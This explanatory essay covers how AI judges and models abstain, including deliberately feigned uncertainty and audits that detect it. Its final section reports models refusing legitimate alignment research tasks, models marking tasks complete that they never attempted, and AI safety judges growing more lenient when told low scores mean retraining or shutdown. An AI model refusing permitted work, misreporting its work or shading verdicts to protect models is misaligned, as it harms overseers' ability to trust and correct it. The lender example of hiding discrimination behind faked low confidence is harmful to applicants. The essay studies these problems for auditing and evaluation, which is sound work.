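The best evidence for separating "conflicting" and "insufficient" verdicts comes from the older panel that Xu tested. When it declined to take a side, it usually gave the right reason. On claims with conflicting evidence, it answered "conflicting" 116 times and "insufficient" six times. On claims with insufficient evidence, it answered "insufficient" 24 times and "conflicting" five times. A developer could send claims marked "insufficient" to a search engine and those marked "conflicting" to a person who can weigh the sources.

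"Not enough evidence" is not a substitute for a "conflicting" verdict. When "conflicting" was unavailable, the panel took a side on 88.7% of the conflicting claims, even though it could have answered "not enough evidence". When "conflicting" was available, it took a side on 18.7%. The instructions for using the new verdict probably explain part of that drop, because the newer models still took a side on about 60% of conflicting claims when given only a short definition of the verdict.

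Comparing two answers requires a further verdict, for when they are equally good. None of these studies tested whether AI judges can keep that separate from conflicting or missing evidence. For the earlier question about taking ibuprofen with lisinopril, the options might read:

| Verdict | When to choose it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| "The answers are equally good" | Both give the same correct advice in different words | Not tested alongside the other two |
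| "The evidence conflicts" | Good studies disagree about whether a week of ibuprofen is safe | The older panel used it on 77% of conflicting claims, after detailed instructions |
| "I need more information" | The right advice depends on kidney disease, which the user hasn't mentioned | The older panel used a similar verdict on 69% of claims with insufficient evidence |

A developer could test all three verdicts by building pairs whose correct verdict is known. Two rewordings of the same correct answer should produce the first verdict, adding a good source that contradicts another should produce the second, and deleting a necessary fact should produce the third. The test also needs ordinary pairs with a clear winner, because without them a judge that calls everything conflicting would score very well. Replacing one of the labels with a meaningless word, as Ling and colleagues did, would show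 whether the judge responds to the verdict's meaning or just to having another option.

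## Judges and institutions with a reason to feign uncertainty

Strategic abstention means declining to judge because of the effects of doing so, and not only because of uncertainty about the case. A company can benefit from a model that seems unsure about certain people, just as a dishonest debater can benefit from a confused judge. But a judge can also abstain strategically for a good reason, such as to leave the decision to someone who knows more.

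### Applicants marked "uncertain"

*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to avoid certain groups of applicants. Refusing them openly could attract regulators, so the lender's model marks them as "uncertain" instead. The lender then sends them into a slow review or makes extra demands until they give up, and regulators see few refusals.

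The model's error rate won't reveal feigned uncertainty, because nobody can score an abstention as wrong. The overall abstention rate doesn't show which cases the model avoided. Suppose two lenders each receive 10,000 applications, 200 of them from one poor neighborhood, and each abstains on 500. The first abstains on 10 of the 200 and the second on 190, but both report an abstention rate of 5%. Comparing abstention rates by neighborhood would reveal the difference, though the second lender could still claim that these applicants are harder to predict.

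A company that tests its own AI model has a similar motive. Suppose the model gives harmful answers on 50 of 1,000 safety tests. If the company's AI judge abstains on 30 of those 50 and the company excludes those 30 tests from the calculation, the reported failure rate falls from 5% to 20/970, or 2.1%.

Rabanser and colleagues showed that a company can make a model report low confidence on chosen cases while the model stays accurate. In a test on loan data, the chosen cases were applicants under 35 with low credit scores who were seeking loans for home improvement. The model's accuracy on these cases was 93.6% before its confidence was lowered and 93.7% after, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

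### Comparing stated confidence with the withheld answers

An auditor can detect feigned uncertainty because the withheld answers are right more often than the stated confidence implies. Suppose a model abstained on 100 cases with a stated confidence of 55%, and the auditor finds that 92 of the withheld answers were right. If the model were calibrated, about 55 would have been right, with a standard deviation of

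√(100 × 0.55 × 0.45) ≈ 5

The actual number is more than seven standard deviations above the expected number, so luck can't explain it. If an abstention is penalized a tenth as much as an error, the model should, on average, have answered these cases.

A single calibration figure for the whole model can hide the problem. The usual one, expected calibration error, sorts cases into bins by stated confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

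ECE = sum over bins of (share of cases in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

If the 100 cases are part of a set of 5,000 and the model is perfectly calibrated on the rest, the 37-point gap adds only 0.74 points to the average (0.02 × 37). In the loan test, the average error rose from 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points, while the gap in the affected bin was 11 points. Rabanser and colleagues therefore set a limit for each bin in their audit.

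Ordinary cases in the same bin can also hide the gap. If the model's confidence is 55% for another 900 applicants and it is right about 495 of them, its accuracy in the bin is (92 + 495)/1,000 = 58.7%, only 3.7 points above its confidence. An auditor who suspects discrimination should therefore also compare confidence with accuracy within each group of applicants.

The auditor also needs to know that the confidence figures come from the model the lender actually uses. Rabanser and colleagues use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the lender prove the gaps are within the limit without revealing the model. The proof took about 0.4 seconds per case for the loan model. For a larger network that guesses people's ages from photos, they estimate 333 seconds per case, or nearly four days for 1,000 photos.

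### What a calibration check can miss

The check works only if the reference data, the cases the auditor uses to test the model, cover the affected group. Detection became less reliable as Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the targeted cases from the reference data. An auditor whose 5,000 applications include none from the poor neighborhood could find the second lender's model perfectly calibrated. Letting the auditor choose the cases is safer, since a dishonest lender could pick ones that make the audit easy to pass.

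The auditor must also obtain the withheld answers, for example by requiring answers for a random sample of abstentions. The auditor then needs to know which answers were right. This is difficult in lending because nobody knows whether an applicant would have repaid a loan they never received. The lender could find out by granting loans to a random sample of the "uncertain" applicants, but some would default.

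Honest underconfidence looks the same as feigned uncertainty. A model may be too cautious about a neighborhood without anyone intending it, so Rabanser and colleagues treat a failed audit as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of manipulation. But a regulator could require a correction without proving intent, since the applicants lose out either way. A lender that keeps the low confidence after learning that 92% of the withheld answers were right has a much weaker excuse.

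The check also covers only the model. If the model is well calibrated but staff take six months to review "uncertain" applicants from one neighborhood and a week to review those from other neighborhoods, the auditor will find the difference only by comparing waiting times and final decisions.

### Leaving the decision to a better informed judge

Strategic abstention can also improve a decision. In *The Swing Voter's Curse*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1996) try to explain why people already at the polls leave parts of the ballot blank. In Illinois in 1994, about 3.1 million people voted for governor but only 2.1 million voted on an amendment to the state constitution. Tiredness, a common reason for abstaining in surveys, is a poor explanation because the amendment came first on the ballot.

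Their explanation also applies to a panel of three judges. Suppose the judges decide by majority vote which of the two earlier ibuprofen answers is right, and a coin toss settles ties. One judge is a pharmacist who knows which answer is right. The other two know only that the more cautious answer, here B, is right in 90% of such pairs. All three want the panel to be right.

| What the two uninformed judges do | Panel's verdict if B is right | Panel's verdict if A is right | Chance the panel is right |
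|---|---|---|---|
| Both vote for B | Right | Wrong | 90% |
| One votes for B, one abstains | Right | Right half the time | 95% |
| Both abstain | Right | Right | 100% |

An uninformed vote for B changes nothing when the pharmacist also votes for B. It can affect the result only when the pharmacist votes for A, and in that case B is wrong. The uninformed judges therefore do better to abstain, even though each is 90% sure of B and voting takes no effort. Feddersen and Pesendorfer named this problem after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value.

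If one uninformed judge always votes for B, the other does better by voting for A than by abstaining, because their votes cancel out and the pharmacist decides. But if both vote for A, they outvote the pharmacist whenever B is right, and the panel is right only 10% of the time. In the full model, some voters are partisans who support one side regardless of the facts, and uninformed voters may vote for the other side to offset them. Raters who did this would spoil the data, because their offsetting votes would look the same as real opinions.

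Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2010), in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, ran the first laboratory test of the theory. They controlled how much each voter knew and varied the share of partisans and the initial odds. Voters behaved as if they were aware of the curse, though they did not adjust for it fully and some adjusted more than others. Turnout, winning margins and the quality of the groups' decisions still closely followed the theory's predictions.

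### When this fits a panel of raters or AI judges

The argument holds only if the judges want the same outcome, a vote combines their verdicts, and a better informed judge will take part. A rater who judges a pair alone can defer to someone else only if the designer escalates abstentions.

It also depends on how much less the other judges know. Suppose the pharmacist is right only 80% of the time and each judge's errors are independent of the others'. The table shows how often the panel is right.

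| Who votes | Other two are each right 60% of the time | Other two are each right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 74% | 83% |
| The pharmacist and one other | 70% | 75% |
| The pharmacist alone | 80% | 80% |

The pharmacist does better alone if the colleagues are right 60% of the time, but all three should vote if the colleagues are right 70% of the time. The colleagues should vote when their odds of being right are better than the square root of the pharmacist's odds. The pharmacist's odds are 4 to 1, so the colleagues need odds better than 2 to 1, or 67%. *Aggregating Information by Voting* analyzes elections in which everyone has some information and leans toward one side, and finds that many voters should still abstain.

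A single abstention gives the worst result in both columns, because a coin toss then settles any disagreement between the two remaining voters. Judges therefore need to coordinate, or the designer needs a better way to break ties. Raters who don't know who else is on the panel can't tell whether an expert will vote. AI judges may also make the same mistakes, as Rao and Callison-Burch found, so a model that abstains may leave the decision to others that are no better informed.

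A designer can avoid these problems by collecting every verdict and giving more weight to the better judges. If errors are independent, the best weight is the natural logarithm of a judge's odds of being right:

| Judge's accuracy | Weight of one vote | Weight of two votes |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 1.69 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 2.77 |

Under the weighted vote, two judges who are right 60% of the time can't outvote the pharmacist, but two who are right 70% of the time can. This matches the best choice in both columns of the previous table. But the designer needs a good estimate of each judge's accuracy, which gold questions can provide. Judges' own confidence ratings are often too high.

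A calibration check can distinguish this kind of abstention from the lender's. An uninformed judge can abstain while truthfully reporting 90% confidence in B, and 90% of those withheld answers will be right. The lender's model outputs confidence scores much lower than its accuracy.

### Do AI judges abstain for ends of their own?

In the lending example, the motive belongs to a company. An AI judge might also have its own aims, such as protecting another model from retraining, and could abstain to pursue them. There seems to be no direct evidence that any AI judge has done so, but several reports from 2025 and 2026 describe related behavior.

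In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models for the UK AI Security Institute: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5. The models acted as research assistants in a simulated AI company. Their tasks included choosing monitors for AI traffic and summarizing experiments on how to change a model's behavior, which in some scenarios was the assistant's own. An AI grader flagged a few cases of possible sabotage, meaning deliberately poor work. People reviewed some of these cases and judged all the ones they reviewed to be false alarms.

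Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often refused tasks, but they did so openly and gave reasons. Sometimes they objected to the aim of the research, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself. At other times they said an AI system shouldn't help train itself without proper human oversight. If they had been protecting themselves, they would probably have refused less often when the research concerned a different model, but the overall refusal rate was about the same. This is only weak evidence against self-protection, because the models could have seen the other model as their replacement.

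An open refusal is easier to handle than feigned uncertainty, since people can read the reason and give the task to someone else. But a poorly designed system can hide a refusal. When the models worked without a user, they had a tool for reporting that a task was complete, and the same two models often used it for tasks they hadn't attempted. The system kept prompting them until they used the tool, so this may have been their only practical way to stop. An AI judge with no way to decline might similarly submit a meaningless verdict.

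Souly and colleagues caution that a model might sabotage work only when it is confident nobody will notice. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it, compared with 12.7% and 17.1% for the Opus 4.5 preview. The researchers also couldn't read GPT-5's full reasoning.

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges change their verdicts when told the consequences. Three open models labeled 1,520 answers safe or unsafe. They were told either nothing about the consequences or one of three things: that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be shut down, or that high-scoring models would be released to millions of people. On two safety benchmarks, these statements lowered the share of answers labeled unsafe by an average of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points, depending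 on the judge and the statement. The largest drop on those benchmarks, from 33.1% to 23.3%, was on subtly harmful answers when the judge was told that high-scoring models would be released.

The results fit poorly with the explanation that the judges were protecting the other model, though they don't rule it out. A protective judge should react most strongly to a shutdown, yet the average drop was smaller for shutdown (2.6 points) than for retraining (3.0). The experiment also had no control statement of similar length without consequences, so any extra text about an evaluation might have made the judges more lenient. A keyword search of 4,560 judgments by the one model that wrote out its reasoning found no mention of the consequences. Gupta and colleagues conclude that reading a judge's reasoning won't reveal the bias, but one would also expect no mention if the judge had no plan to protect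 the other model.

Other tests measure whether judges favor their own work. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines self-preference bias as a judge's systematic tendency to favor or disfavor its own outputs. Anthropic tested for a version of this bias in Claude Mythos Preview by telling the model that Claude had written the transcript it was rating. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the results, the label raised ratings by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, while the older Claude Haiku 4.5 showed clearer favoritism. *The Quiet Bundling*, a newsletter's study of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 as coding agents, found that neither rated its own company's code more favorably.

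These results suggest that recent models have little bias when they score their own company's work, but a judge could score fairly and still abstain selectively, which none of these experiments tested. Researchers could test this directly by adding a "cannot tell" verdict to the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, along with a control statement that mentions no consequences. They would then require verdicts on a random sample of the abstentions. If the judge abstained more on harmful answers only when a low score meant shutdown, and its forced verdicts on those answers were mostly right, it was probably abstaining on answers it could judge.
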